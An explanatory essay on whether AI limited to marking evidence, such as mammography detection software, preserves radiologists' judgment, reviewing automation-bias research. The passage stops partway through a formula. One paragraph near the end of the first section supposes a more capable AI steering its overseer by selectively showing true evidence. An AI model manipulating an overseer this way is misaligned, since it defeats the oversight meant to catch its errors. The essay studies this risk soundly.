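# Does restricting AI to pointing, rather than concluding, preserve human judgment?

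## What pointing and concluding mean, and how to tell whether judgment survives

Many AI systems advise a person who makes the final decision. Some state an answer, such as a diagnosis, a risk rating or a recommended action. Others show the person where to look or what evidence exists, and leave the answer open. Restricting AI to this second role is appealing because the person still has to reach a conclusion, which should keep human judgment in use. Researchers have had more than twenty-five years to test that idea, mostly in breast-cancer screening, where radiologists have used marking software since 1998.

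Suppose a radiologist is examining a mammogram, a set of breast X-rays, to decide whether to recall a woman for further tests. She finds nothing that clearly warrants a recall, then turns on the software, which marks two spots. One is a harmless calcium deposit and the other is overlapping normal tissue. The woman does have a tumour, but it is faint and in an unmarked part of the breast. The radiologist checks both spots and correctly dismisses them. She can now search the rest of the images again or move on to the next patient.

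Two marks is an ordinary number. *Computer Aided Detection*, a handbook chapter by Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues on the risks and benefits of such software, cites a study in which the program that then led the market averaged 2.06 marks per case. The software in this scene gave no diagnosis, so it can't have given a wrong one. But if the radiologist moves on after seeing the marks, and would have searched again without them, the software has still changed the outcome for this patient.

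The program in the scene is an example of computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks possible abnormalities on medical images and leaves their interpretation to the clinician. The clinician who examines the image and decides is called the reader. A mark is a sign the software places on an image or text to draw attention to a spot. An unmarked finding is a real problem that the software failed to mark, like the faint tumour.

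An AI points when it shows a location, passage or piece of evidence without stating a conclusion. It concludes when it gives a verdict, diagnosis, rating or recommended action. For language models, the purest form of pointing is evidence-only assistance, meaning search results and quoted passages with no reasoning, verdict or confidence level attached.

### From a bare mark to an action

Real products range from pointing to concluding. The M1000 ImageChecker, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved in June 1998, is at the pointing end. The FDA (1998) described a procedure in which the radiologist first reads the mammogram in the usual way, then activates the software and looks at the highlighted areas on a monitor. She then rechecks those areas on the original mammogram for anything she missed. The approval record, *Premarket Approval (PMA)*, gives the purpose as "minimizing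 observational oversights".

That purpose covers only part of the problem. The FDA estimated that for every 80 cancers routine screening found, another 20 went undetected until later. Readers had overlooked about half of those 20, and the other half had visible features that looked benign. A bare mark can help a reader find a cancer she overlooked. It is much less clear how it could help when she has already seen the cancer and judged it harmless, unless she takes the mark as a reason for suspicion, in which case she is using it as a small diagnosis.

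Newer software often displays a level of suspicion next to each mark. MammoScreen 4, which the FDA cleared in July 2025, marks each finding, names its type and scores it from one to ten. It also scores each breast and the whole mammogram. The clearance documents, which Innolitics reproduces online, describe the clinician as the "sole decision-maker" in every case. That may be true in law, but MammoScreen concludes as well as points, because scoring a finding means reaching a conclusion about it.

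A list of options is further along the scale. A diagnostic program that lists five possible diseases leaves the choice to the doctor, but it has already selected which diseases to show her. A disease missing from the list is in much the same position as an unmarked tumour.

Some programs go further and return a verdict. IDx-DR examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. According to The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet, it returns one of two results when the photographs are good enough: the patient has more than mild disease and should see an eye specialist, or does not and should come back in 12 months. No clinician has to interpret the image. At the far end of the range, the software acts. In September 2026, the company Vara obtained European certification for software that issues reports on normal breast-screening exams without direct review by a radiologist, according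 to Blake (2026), in *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports*. The certification covers 32 countries.

US regulators draw a line across this scale. The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) defines detection devices as systems that mark, highlight or "in any other manner direct attention to portions of an image", and puts diagnosis and triage software in separate classes. The technical distinction is less clear, because detection software has to separate suspicious patterns from harmless ones to decide which spots to mark. Every marked or unmarked spot therefore reflects some sort of classification. What the reader sees still includes the machine's assessment, even though the software doesn't state a conclusion.

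### Four stages of help, two ways to go wrong

The standard way to describe how much of a task a machine has taken over comes from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. They wrote for engineers who had to decide which functions to automate and how far, and they started from the observation that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. Their model divides a task into four stages:

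1. gathering information, where a machine can filter what reaches the person or direct attention to part of it;
2. analysing it, where a machine can combine several signals into an assessment;
3. choosing an action, where a machine can recommend or select what to do;
4. carrying the action out.

In a hospital, a machine might flag abnormal symptoms, combine them into a diagnosis, recommend a drug, and run the pump that delivers it. The machine can do more of the work at some stages than at others. For example, a doctor may choose the treatment by herself after a fully automatic diagnosis.

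A bare mark belongs to the gathering stage and a suspicion score to the analysis stage. IDx-DR covers both analysis and choice, since "see a specialist" is an instruction, and Vara's software reaches the last stage by filing the report. Restricting AI to pointing therefore means keeping it at the first stage, at least as far as the person can see. Researchers dispute whether the stages predict how well people perform. Jamieson and Skraaning, human-factors researchers who criticize such frameworks, hold that the model has "questionable predictive value" and doubt its use in designing highly automated systems. The model is still good enough for the less demanding task of sorting products.

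*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on experiments with simulated flight, distinguishes two characteristic errors people make with such aids. An omission error happens when a person misses a problem because the machine did not signal it, as when the radiologist moves on and leaves the unmarked tumour behind. A commission error happens when a person acts on a machine's wrong signal, either without checking it against other information or despite information that contradicts it. The radiologist would have made this error if she had recalled a healthy woman because of a mark on harmless tissue. Automation bias, the tendency to let a machine's output replace one's own search or weighing of evidence, causes both errors.

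Both errors also occur in clinical work other than reading images. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes an experiment with software that warns of mistakes in prescriptions. Correct warnings cut prescribing errors by 58.8 percent, while incorrect support raised them by 86.6 percent. Participants acted on false alerts. When the software failed to raise an alert, they also missed 28.7 percent more of the errors than they did with no software, even though nobody had asked it to certify anything as safe.

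Medical studies usually report sensitivity, the share of diseased cases that the reader catches, and specificity, the share of healthy cases that she correctly passes. Omission errors lower sensitivity, and commission errors on healthy patients lower specificity. The software has its own sensitivity and specificity, and its makers can generally raise one by lowering the other. Alberdi and colleagues cite a reported sensitivity of up to 90 percent for the leading program, which also produces many false marks. Since few screened women have cancer, nearly all the marks that a reader sees in a working day are on healthy tissue.

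### Three meanings of "preserved"

The claim that pointing preserves human judgment may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

The most modest claim is that the person decides at least as accurately with the software as she did before. Testing this requires measuring sensitivity and specificity with and without the software, as most studies of CAD have done.

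A stronger claim is that the person's judgment stays independent, meaning that their errors do not follow the machine's. This matters wherever the person serves as a check, because a second checker helps only to the extent that it catches what the first misses. British breast screening has two people read each mammogram for this reason. Yesil (2026), in *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*, reports that a trial now under way will enrol 700,000 women at 30 sites to test whether software can replace the second human reader. The value of that arrangement depends on how often the software and the remaining human miss the same cancer. If the software's output influences the human, the two readings are no longer independent.

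The remaining claim is that the person keeps the skill to do the work when the software is switched off. The worry that people lose this skill is older than modern AI. Alberdi and colleagues recount the "ironies of automation" that Lisanne Bainbridge described in industrial control in 1983. Automation left operators with monitoring and emergencies, the critical parts of the job, and took away the daily practice that prepared them for those parts. The only direct test is to remove the software after a period of use and see how the person performs.

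A reader's accuracy with the software, her skill without it, and her independence from its marks can change separately. She may be more accurate with the software than she ever was alone while her ability to work alone decays. Another reader may read as well as ever when the system is down but rely on the marks whenever they are there, so she has kept her skill but lost her independence. Accuracy may be enough for a hospital that wants to find more cancers next year, but anyone who relies on a human to catch the software's failures needs that human to be independent, and average accuracy doesn't show whether she is.

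### Why a steady average can hide a loss

Suppose 100 women have cancer and the software marks the tumour in 80 of them. One reader examines all 100 mammograms without the software, then again with it after enough time has passed to forget them.

| Invented example | Caught without the software | Caught with the software |
|---|---|---|
| 80 cancers that the software marks | 64 (80%) | 70 (87.5%) |
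| 20 cancers that it does not mark | 16 (80%) | 10 (50%) |
| All 100 cancers | 80 (80%) | 80 (80%) |

With the software, she finds six more of the cancers it marked and misses six more of those it did not, and the two groups of six are different women. Her sensitivity is 80 percent both times, so a study that reported only the bottom row would find that the software made no difference.

The change shows up in the correction rate, which is how often the person is right on cases where the AI is wrong. In this example it falls from 80 percent to 50 percent. Over-reliance means doing worse on those cases with assistance than without it, and here it amounts to 30 percentage points. For simplicity, the example leaves out healthy women with false marks. The full correction rate would include them, and being right in those cases means dismissing the mark.

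The same table shows that using the software makes the reader's errors depend on the software's. Without it, she misses 20 percent of the cancers, whether or not the software would have marked them. Working separately, she and the software would therefore let only 4 cancers in 100 escape them both. When she reads with the software, 10 escape both.

The problem gets harder to see as the software improves, because the reader's overall sensitivity can rise even if she stops catching the cancers that the software misses. Let *p* be the share of cancers that the software marks, *m* the share of marked cancers that the aided reader catches, and *c* her correction rate, the share of unmarked cancers that she catches. Her overall sensitivity is then *pm* + (1 − *p*)*c*. With the numbers above, that is 0.8 × 0.875 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.8. Now suppose better software marks 95 percent of cancers and *m* stays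 the same. Even if her correction rate fell to zero, so that she was no longer a check on the software, her overall sensitivity would be about 83 percent, which is higher than when she worked alone.

Skitka ran a real experiment with the same structure. In it, 80 undergraduates did simulated flight tasks with 100 events to respond to, such as a gauge moving into its red zone. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told this group that the aid could fail and that the gauges were always accurate. The aided group did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68. But on the six events that the aid failed to announce, aided participants missed 2.44 on average and unaided participants 0.18, which are detection rates of roughly 59 and 97 percent. The participants did not overestimate the aid's reliability. On average they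 estimated that it announced about 81 percent of events, when it announced 94 percent. Because the aid also recommended responses, the experiment tested concluding as well as pointing, so it cannot settle how marks alone affect radiologists.

A low correction rate does not necessarily mean that the software's marks caused the reader's misses. A reader may catch only half of the unmarked cancers because the cancers that software misses are hard for everyone. When Alberdi and colleagues reanalysed a British study of CAD, they found that the software tended to mark cancers that readers would have caught without it and to miss most of those they would have missed. Experiments on unmarked cancers therefore have to compare how readers perform on the same images with and without the marks.

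The definition of a correct decision also matters. Suppose the radiologist in the opening scene had recalled her patient because one of the two false marks looked worrying. The patient has cancer, so most studies would record a success, even though the radiologist never saw the tumour. Alberdi and colleagues went through the reports from the British study to see which spot had prompted each recall. Among women with cancer, about 13.5 percent of recalls were prompted by a spot that was not cancerous, and the share was the same with the software as without it.

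## Three views on whether pointing is enough

Designers, psychologists and safety engineers disagree about whether people keep their judgment when an AI only marks things for them to look at. Some hold that they do, because a mark can make them look again but gives them no reason to look less. Others hold that marking something is already a conclusion, and that leaving it unmarked is often a stronger one. Still others think the debate shouldn't be about the form of the output, since the same output can be safe in one workplace and dangerous in another.

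### A mark adds a look and removes none

The designers of CAD meant it as a safety net. The radiologist searches the images before the marks appear, so the marks can only send her back to particular places. *Biomedical imaging research*, a review of the field, describes this "second reader" arrangement as the accepted model for mammography. When the FDA approved a second program, MammoReader, in January 2002, it described the program's purpose in almost the same words it had used for the ImageChecker.

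The radiologist first searches on her own, then checks the software's marks. If she never withdraws a recall because of the software, she recalls every woman she would have recalled alone, plus any she adds after checking the marks. She therefore still catches every cancer she would have caught without the software. When the software fails to mark a tumour, she is as likely to find it as she would have been without the software. The only drawbacks are extra time and some extra recalls of healthy women. Alberdi and colleagues, who doubt this argument, sum it up in their handbook chapter as the claim that computer support "could do no harm".

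The argument depends on the rule against withdrawing a recall. The device's 1998 labelling contains a version of this rule: if the software leaves a site unmarked, the user "should not be dissuaded from working up a finding" there. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why Are People's Decisions Sometimes Worse with Computer Support?*, similarly describe the designers' intention that the software should help to prevent missed cancers and never cause a cancer to be missed.

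A mark also leaves the interpretation to the doctor. She can accept a verdict without looking at the image, but to use a mark alone she has to look at the spot and decide what it is. If the software has marked ordinary tissue, the evidence of its mistake is in the spot she is examining. A doctor who receives an all-clear from a program like IDx-DR has no comparable reason to look at the retina herself.

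Some users describe their work this way. *Implementing computer‑aided detection for TB active case finding* reports on staff of the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières in Manila who used software that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis. They said they examined a patient's case more thoroughly when the software's output differed from their own assessment, and felt more confident when it agreed. These are self-reports, and the software showed a score as well as a heatmap of suspicious areas, so it was concluding as well as pointing. The extra confidence is justified only if the staff and the software don't tend to make the same mistakes.

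Miller (2023) makes the broadest case for withholding the answer in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*. He asks the reader to imagine two friends with excellent judgement. Bluster always announces the right decision, even when unsure of it, and then defends it. Prudence asks what you propose to do, gives you the evidence for and against it, and does the same for any alternative you raise, but never gives an answer. When Miller put the choice to an audience of more than 100 people, only three preferred Bluster. This result only shows which friend people liked, and he also cites experiments in which participants least liked the designs that best reduced over-reliance.

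Most decision software resembles Bluster. Miller thinks it should resemble Prudence. He proposes "evaluative AI", which supplies evidence for and against the hypotheses a person is considering, instead of a recommendation to accept or reject. He gives two reasons. First, a recommendation reduces the person's control, because it determines which option gets discussed. Second, recommendations fit badly with how people reason. People explain something puzzling by thinking of possible explanations, looking for evidence for and against them, and settling on one, at least for now. A doctor who receives a machine's diagnosis also has to work out why the machine produced it, which takes effort away from studying the patient's symptoms.

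Research on expert decision-making gives this some support. Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixated on their first idea did badly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. The best decisions came from trainees who jumped to a conclusion and then tried to refute it. Conventional explanations offer little help with refuting a conclusion because they typically leave out evidence against the machine's answer and for the alternatives.

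His example is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions that highlights three of seven possible diagnoses as likely. The doctor picks one, say basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. The tool then lists the lesion's location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding as evidence for it, and the asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent colour change as evidence against. She can then examine any of the other diagnoses. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) presents a working tool of this kind, which shows evidence for and against different diagnoses on a set of skin-cancer images.

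Evaluative AI does more than point in the strict sense. It has already narrowed seven diagnoses to three, and when it lists a lesion's colour as evidence *for* a diagnosis, it states which way the colour counts. Like CAD, it is based on the premise that people judge better when the machine stops short of an answer.

Miller recommends evaluative AI for medium- and high-stakes decisions that come up infrequently and leave time to explore, and he accepts that recommendations may work best for decisions at scale. Breast screening, the field with the longest record of pointing, is high-stakes but also high-volume, so it falls partly outside that scope. Miller also concedes that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) notes that evaluative AI takes more mental effort and that decision makers may prefer a simple recommendation.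 *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) gives these concerns some support, reporting an experiment in which the approach did not improve decisions and participants engaged only superficially with the evidence for and against.

### An image without marks is already a verdict

The opposing view starts from the premise that an unmarked image is also an output, because the radiologist knows that the software has analysed it and found nothing to mark. How much that should reassure her can be calculated.

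A hypothetical detector marks 90 percent of mammograms with cancer and 70 percent of healthy ones, leaving the other 10 percent and 30 percent unmarked. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, the odds of cancer after seeing either output equal the odds before, multiplied by that output's rate among women with cancer and divided by its rate among healthy women.

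- A mark multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3.
- The absence of any mark multiplies them by 0.1/0.3, or about 0.33.

If 5 women in 1,000 have cancer, 10,000 mammograms divide as follows.

| Illustrative detector | Cancer | Healthy | Chance of cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one mark | 45 | 6,965 | 1 in 156 |
| No mark | 5 | 2,985 | 1 in 598 |
| All women | 50 | 9,950 | 1 in 200 |

The chance of cancer is 1 in 200 before the software checks an image, 1 in 156 if it marks the image, and 1 in 598 if it doesn't. A mark is therefore hardly a reason to change one's mind. Although the software's stated purpose is to draw attention to cancers, it is better at indicating their absence.

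The numbers are close to those reported for the ImageChecker. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) report in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* that it left 23 to 41 percent of the healthy cases unmarked in the sets a British trial used. At those rates, a mark multiplies the odds of cancer by 1.2 to 1.5, and the absence of marks divides them by 2.3 to 4.1. They conclude that in many instances the absence of marks may be more informative than their presence.

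This happens because designers of screening software deliberately tolerate many false marks in order to miss as few cancers as possible. Let *s* be the share of cancer cases that the software marks and *q* the share of healthy cases that it leaves unmarked. A mark multiplies the odds of cancer by *s*/(1 − *q*), and the absence of marks multiplies them by (1 − *s*)/*q*. For any detector that beats chance, the absence of marks is the stronger evidence whenever *q* is closer to one half than *s* is. The designers' choice pushes *s* towards 1 and leaves *q* somewhere in the middle. Improving the software so that it misses fewer cancers strengthens the effect. If it marked 98 percent of cancer cases and still left 30 percent of healthy ones unmarked, the absence of marks would cut the odds to a fifteenth of their previous value.

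Suppose a radiologist notices a vague density on a woman's mammogram. From the image alone, she puts the chance of cancer at 4 percent, and she recalls anyone above 3 percent. If the software has marked the mammogram, her estimate rises to about 5 percent and she recalls the woman. If it has marked nothing, her estimate falls to about 1.4 percent and she doesn't. Whether she recalls the woman therefore depends on what the software marked, even though it never stated a conclusion.

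The calculation treats the whole mammogram as either marked or unmarked. A single spot that the radiologist has already noticed should instead be compared with harmless spots that look like it. If the software marks 90 percent of the cancerous spots and 30 percent of the harmless lookalikes, a mark triples the odds of cancer and its absence divides them by seven, so either result works as a small diagnosis of that spot.

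So a rational reader will use the absence of marks, and research on warning systems gives reasons to think this isn't a mistake. Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, distinguishes compliance, which means acting because a warning has appeared, from reliance, which means holding off because none has. Both can be sensible. A driver whose oil-pressure light stays off doesn't pull over every few miles to check the engine, and if the engine fails without warning, that doesn't show that she should have. Alberdi and colleagues cite Meyer for the point that missing a hazard because no warning appeared is "not necessarily an error", since relying on the system may be cost-effective.

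The table shows that fewer than 2 in 1,000 bare images contain a cancer, compared with more than 6 in 1,000 marked images. A radiologist who has time for a second look at only some of her cases should therefore spend it on the marked ones. For the same reason, the handbook chapter by Alberdi and colleagues describes a plain instruction to disregard the marks and their absence as possibly "normatively incorrect", meaning that a radiologist who followed it would make worse decisions than the available information allows.

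There is also evidence that people make too little use of such aids. In *Leaving money on the table* (2025), 127 participants tried to detect a signal with and without a diagnostic aid. With the aid, they consistently did worse than the best available strategy would have allowed, and according to the study's subtitle, they used more useful aids less efficiently. Meyer's earlier experiment, *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, found more than one kind of poor use. Students adjusted only partly to how valid the warnings were and kept responding to worthless ones throughout.

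Radiologists also have trouble combining a program's finding with the base rate of cancer. In *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?*, Branch, Williams and colleagues (2022) gave 28 radiologists the base rate, a hypothetical program's hit rate and false-alarm rate, and its finding of "positive" or "negative", but not the mammogram. The radiologists' estimates of the chance of cancer were on average 30 percentage points too high. They overestimated after both positive and negative findings, even when the program's hit rate was 100 percent and a negative finding therefore ruled out cancer.

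That result is evidence against any theory in which radiologists work out the value of a bare image and search accordingly. It is weaker evidence against the idea that they come to rely on a bare image, because the program in this test announced a finding outright, the participants had only a few minutes, and an estimate on a slider may have little to do with how long someone keeps searching. Radiologists can also come to rely on a bare image without calculating its value. Alberdi and colleagues point out in their handbook chapter that readers learn from experience that the software is fallible, but also that in many situations it is normally right.

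The defence of reliance is sound for a single decision, but it fails when the person's job is to catch the software's mistakes, because relying on the software makes her more likely to repeat them. The bare images in the table include those of 5 women with cancer. A radiologist who searches bare images less carefully will miss more of these cancers, even if following the odds was reasonable each time.

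Relying on the absence of marks can also mislead radiologists because the factor of 0.33 is an average over all cancers. Suppose the software marks only 75 percent of mammograms with faint tumours. An unmarked image then multiplies the odds of a faint tumour by 0.25/0.3, about 0.83, which is almost no reassurance. The software in the British trial tended to miss the same cancers as readers, so the average would give readers too much reassurance about the cancers they were already likely to miss. The average can also change. If a new scanner caused the software to leave 30 percent of cancer cases unmarked, the absence of marks would carry no information, and a radiologist who had learned to rely on it would have no immediate way of knowing.

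Researchers at City University in London set out to measure how much harm this does in practice by studying working mammogram readers.

### The system around the output matters more than its form

Reliability engineers instead treat the radiologist and the software as two parts of one system and ask how often the pair fails. The handbook chapter by Alberdi and colleagues traces the idea to Sorkin and Woods, who showed in 1985 that tuning a computer as though it worked alone does not always give the best result when a person works with it.

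A program that detects fewer cancers can help a radiologist find more of them if it marks the ones she would miss. Suppose she finds 80 out of 100 cancers on her own. One program marks 90 of the 100, including all 80 that she would find anyway and 10 that she would miss. A second program marks only 75, but they include 18 of the 20 that she would miss. If she acts on every correct mark and otherwise reads as before, she finds 90 cancers with the first program and 98 with the second.

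Now suppose she also relies on the absence of marks, and so misses 40 percent of the unmarked cancers she would have found alone. The more sensitive program leaves no such cancers, so she still finds 90. The other program leaves 23, of which she misses about 9, and her total drops to 89. Both programs only point, but which one is better depends on how she responds to unmarked findings, and testing the software by itself could not reveal that.

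The same approach exposes a gap in the argument that marks can do no harm. The argument holds only if the radiologist's first search, which produces group A, is the same search she would have made without the software, and it may not be. Alberdi and colleagues suggest that a radiologist who expects marks may provisionally leave a borderline case as "no recall" when, on her own, she would have recalled the woman to be safe. If no mark appears, the decision stands. The radiologist has followed the procedure and never withdrawn a recall, but the patient misses follow-up tests she would have had without the software.

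Incentives can have the same effect. A screening programme has to limit recalls, because false alarms use up clinic time that women with cancer need. If marks lead a radiologist to recall more women, she has to be stricter elsewhere to stay within the limit. Alberdi and colleagues regard this as a reasonable response, whether or not it is intentional. She may find more cancers overall and still miss some that she would have caught without the marks.

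Their 2009 paper describes many such ways to miss a cancer, several of which don't involve trusting the software. Checking false marks leaves less time for searching. A reader may also dismiss a correct mark along with a cluster of obviously wrong ones around it, in which case the software has done harm even though it pointed to the right place. Training readers not to be complacent would not prevent these errors, because complacency doesn't cause them.

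Alberdi and colleagues conclude that a single safeguard can easily miss its target. For example, a rule that radiologists must log a provisional decision before seeing any marks is aimed at readers who cut their search short when they see an image without marks. But logging takes time, so if time pressure was shortening the search, the rule could make the problem worse. The rule also wouldn't help if the main problem was that readers had become stricter about borderline cases, because they would log those stricter decisions.

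If procedure can make pointing unsafe, it should also be able to make concluding safe. A clinic could have software give a full verdict on every mammogram, but require the radiologist to commit to her own decision before anyone opens that verdict and have a colleague settle any disagreements. The verdict on a case can't sway her, because she decides before seeing it. She is much better placed to catch the software's mistakes than a radiologist who is shown only bare marks, but sees them from the start and has half a minute per case. Her protection isn't complete, since Alberdi and colleagues warn that just knowing a tool is available can make people put in less effort, much as members of a group do when they share responsibility.

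Pilots have strict instructions to treat every message from their collision-avoidance system as a genuine alert that demands an immediate, high-priority response. By contrast, according to the ImageChecker's label, radiologists should keep pursuing a finding whether or not the software has marked it. Whether either instruction makes sense for a given machine depends on how often the machine is wrong, how much time the person has, and how much harm a mistake would do.

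This view is harder to act on than the other two. A regulator can tell from a product description whether software displays a diagnosis, but testing the whole system means testing it with its actual users, caseload and time limits, and again whenever any of those change. An overall improvement wouldn't settle the matter either, because, as Alberdi and colleagues note, an aid could lower the risk for the average patient while raising it for patients of a certain age or ethnic group. They also acknowledge that their map of causes is incomplete and does not show which causes matter most in a given workplace. Someone could therefore accept this view and still favour a ban on verdicts as a simple rule of thumb, provided that verdicts usually do more damage than marks.

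### Where the views make different predictions

Cancers the software leaves unmarked provide the most direct test of these views. If a mark only prompts an extra look, readers should catch as many of these cancers with the software as without it, on the same images. If readers treat the absence of a mark as evidence against cancer, they should catch fewer. On the systems view, the result should vary with the reader, the case and the working conditions.

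A laboratory result may not hold in a clinic, where cancer is rare and radiologists use the same software for years. Over that time, they could learn when to distrust it, or they could gradually lose their ability to read without it. The safety-net argument is little help in predicting these effects, because it compares two readings by a radiologist whose skill stays the same.

Pointing could also do harm and still be the better choice. That depends on whether people do even worse when a machine states a wrong conclusion, which researchers have examined in a meta-analysis of experiments on the stages of automation. It also depends on whether changing the procedure can repair the damage. Changing when the marks appear, or how many there are, should help if the harm comes from timing and workload. If it comes from the information that marks and their absence carry, such changes can limit the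 harm, but it will persist as long as the reader sees the marks and can draw an inference from them.

All three views developed around software that is about as good as its users, or worse, at a narrow task. A radiologist can usually judge a marked spot for herself. But someone overseeing an AI system more capable than she is may be unable to judge the evidence it shows her, and the system could steer her to a conclusion by choosing what to show, even if every passage is true and relevant.

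## Do readers miss more of what the software does not mark?

The City University researchers began with data from a trial that had found no effect. In that trial, Taylor and colleagues at University College London tested the R2 ImageChecker with readers from the British breast-screening programme to see whether less qualified readers, especially radiographers, could use it to do the second reading in place of a radiologist.

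Fifty readers (30 consultant radiologists, 15 trained radiographers and five breast clinicians) each read the same 180 cases twice, once with the software's marks and once without, in random order and at least a week apart. Sixty of the women had cancer. Routine screening had caught 40 of these cancers. The other 20 were found between screening rounds, and a panel of radiologists who reviewed the earlier mammograms judged that screening had missed them. In the sessions with marks, readers were told to study the films as usual before looking at a printout showing the marks.

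On average, the marks made no significant difference to sensitivity or specificity. To test whether readers had learned to ignore the marks because most were false, Alberdi and colleagues compared each reader's decisions on the same case with and without the software. About 28 percent of the decisions changed. Readers who had been unsure about a healthy woman without the software tended to move towards not recalling her when they used it. There was no such pattern for women with cancer. The researchers suspected that readers were taking the absence of marks as reassurance. Some movement of this kind would happen anyway, because a reader who hesitates over a healthy case one week will often pass it the next.

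The trial had too few unmarked cancers to test the suspicion that readers miss more of what the software does not mark. Published counts of the cancers the software missed range from about 15 to 19 of the 60, and in most of those cases it had marked something else on the image. Only one or two cancers in each set of 60 cases had no marks anywhere on the image.

### Sixty cases chosen to make the software fail

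Alberdi and colleagues obtained 60 more cases from the software's manufacturer for their own experiment, reported in 2004. Thirty of the women had cancer, and the software had missed 20 of those cancers. It had marked nothing in nine of them and only the wrong places in the other 11. Twenty readers who had taken part in the trial read all 60 cases with the software's marks.

The researchers did not warn the readers that the software would do much worse than before. They also disguised the change by making the new set the same size as each of the trial's three sets, with nearly as many correctly marked cancers. This fooled at least some readers. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire afterwards, four thought the software had missed the usual proportion of cancers, and five found the marks more useful than before because fewer were distracting.

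These readers recalled 52 percent of the women with cancer, compared with 76 percent for readers with marks in the original trial. At least 18 of the 20 readers decided against recall for seven of the nine cancers on images without marks, and all 20 did so for two of those seven.

The researchers originally wanted only to estimate how often readers fail when the software does, so they had not planned a comparison without marks. But the low figure could have arisen because the software misled the readers or because the cases were very hard. So they recruited 19 other readers to examine the same mammograms without the software.

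| Share of correct decisions | With marks (20 readers) | Without marks (19 readers) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 cancers, no marks on the image | 21% | 46% |
| 11 cancers, marks only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| 10 cancers, correctly marked | 81% | 90% |
| 18 healthy women, no marks on the image | 94% | 88% |
| 12 healthy women, false marks | 92% | 87% |

The differences for both kinds of missed cancer were statistically significant. The nine-point difference for correctly marked cancers was not.

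The cases were hard. Six senior readers from the group without the software reviewed the 30 cancers again, knowing where each tumour was. From their comments, the researchers classed six cancers as probably invisible on a mammogram. Four of these were on images the software had left unmarked, and two were on images it had marked in the wrong place. Without these six, readers with the software caught 33 percent of the remaining cancers on unmarked images, and readers without it caught 54 percent. On wrongly marked images, the figures were 55 and 67 percent. Both differences were still significant, so the difficulty of the cases does not account for the gap.

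A difference between the two groups of readers might explain the result. The researchers could not assign readers to the groups at random, because they planned the second study only after seeing the results of the first. Twelve of the 20 readers with marks were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 without. If one group was more reluctant to recall women, the groups' results would differ for a reason unrelated to the software.

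The table contains signs of such a difference. The readers with marks recalled fewer women in every row, including healthy women and women whose tumours the software had marked correctly. Odds make it easier to compare rows that start from very different levels. With the six invisible cancers left out, having the marks multiplied the odds of recall as follows:

- 0.42 for cancers on images without marks;
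- 0.60 for cancers with marks only in the wrong place;
- 0.47 for correctly marked cancers;
- 0.47 for healthy women without marks and 0.58 for healthy women with false marks.

The readers' odds of recalling women with correctly marked cancers halved, which should not have happened if only missing marks had misled them. The readers seem to have been stricter about recalling women in general, and perhaps slightly more so when the software marked nothing. The software may have caused the general strictness, since readers who expect help may be less willing to recall borderline cases, but they may also have been stricter from the start.

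The two cancers that nobody recalled with marks also suggest that some of the advantage of reading without marks came from a greater willingness to recall women rather than from seeing more tumours. Of the 19 readers without the software, six recalled one of these women and four recalled the other, although at least two of the senior readers could not see the tumours even with a magnifying glass. The readers who recalled the women were probably worried by something else on the image.

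The program also failed unusually often, missing two thirds of the cancers in this set, compared with roughly 30 percent in the trial where these readers had learned what to expect from it. Half of the women had cancer, compared with fewer than one in 100 in ordinary screening. Neither figure can explain the difference between the two groups of readers, because both groups read the same cases. But these figures make it risky to assume that the difference would be as large in a clinic.

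### The same readers with and without marks

Every reader in the original trial read every case both with and without the software, so readers can be compared with themselves, which avoids the problem of unequal groups. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008), in *CAD in mammography*, re-examined 2,889 of the trial's paper reports, on which readers had drawn and rated each suspicious spot. They set aside 14 cancers that all 50 readers had recalled both times. An expert radiologist identified 82 cancerous features in the other 45 cases. The software had marked 48 of them correctly, left 33 unmarked and labelled one as the wrong type of abnormality.

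With the software, readers were 2.0 percentage points more likely to rate a correctly marked feature as suspicious, but 3.7 points less likely to do so for the other 34 features. Because there were more correctly marked features, the two changes almost cancelled out, and the average fell by 0.4 points, which was not significant. The readers had not ignored the marks, even though the average barely changed.

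With the software, the same readers identified more of the marked features and fewer of the unmarked ones. If the software had only made them stricter, they would have rated both groups as suspicious less often. This result is therefore better evidence that missing marks matter than the larger differences from 2004.

However, the effect was small. A fall of 3.7 points means that a reader misses about one more unmarked feature in every 27. Missing a feature doesn't always mean missing a patient's cancer, because a woman may have several cancerous features and the reader needs to spot only one to recall her. The readers were also new to this kind of software, so they had not had years to come to trust it or learn its weaknesses.

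False marks had a larger effect than correct ones, making readers 4.9 points more likely to rate a harmless spot as suspicious. The marks were supposed to stop readers overlooking things, but readers apparently also used them to judge spots they had already seen.

The average reader may not be the best guide to who is harmed. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, separated the trial's effects by cancer difficulty and reader ability. A cancer's difficulty *d* was the share of readers who missed it without the software. A reader's ability *s* was her sensitivity plus her specificity minus one, both measured without the software. Someone who recalls women at random scores 0 and a perfect reader scores 1. The 50 readers scored between 0.37 and 0.76.

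The researchers then fitted two statistical models, one to the readings with marks and one to the readings without. Each model estimates the probability *p* that a reader of ability *s* recalls a cancer of difficulty *d*. The estimated impact of the software is the difference between them:

impact(*d*, *s*) = *p* with marks(*d*, *s*) − *p* without marks(*d*, *s*)

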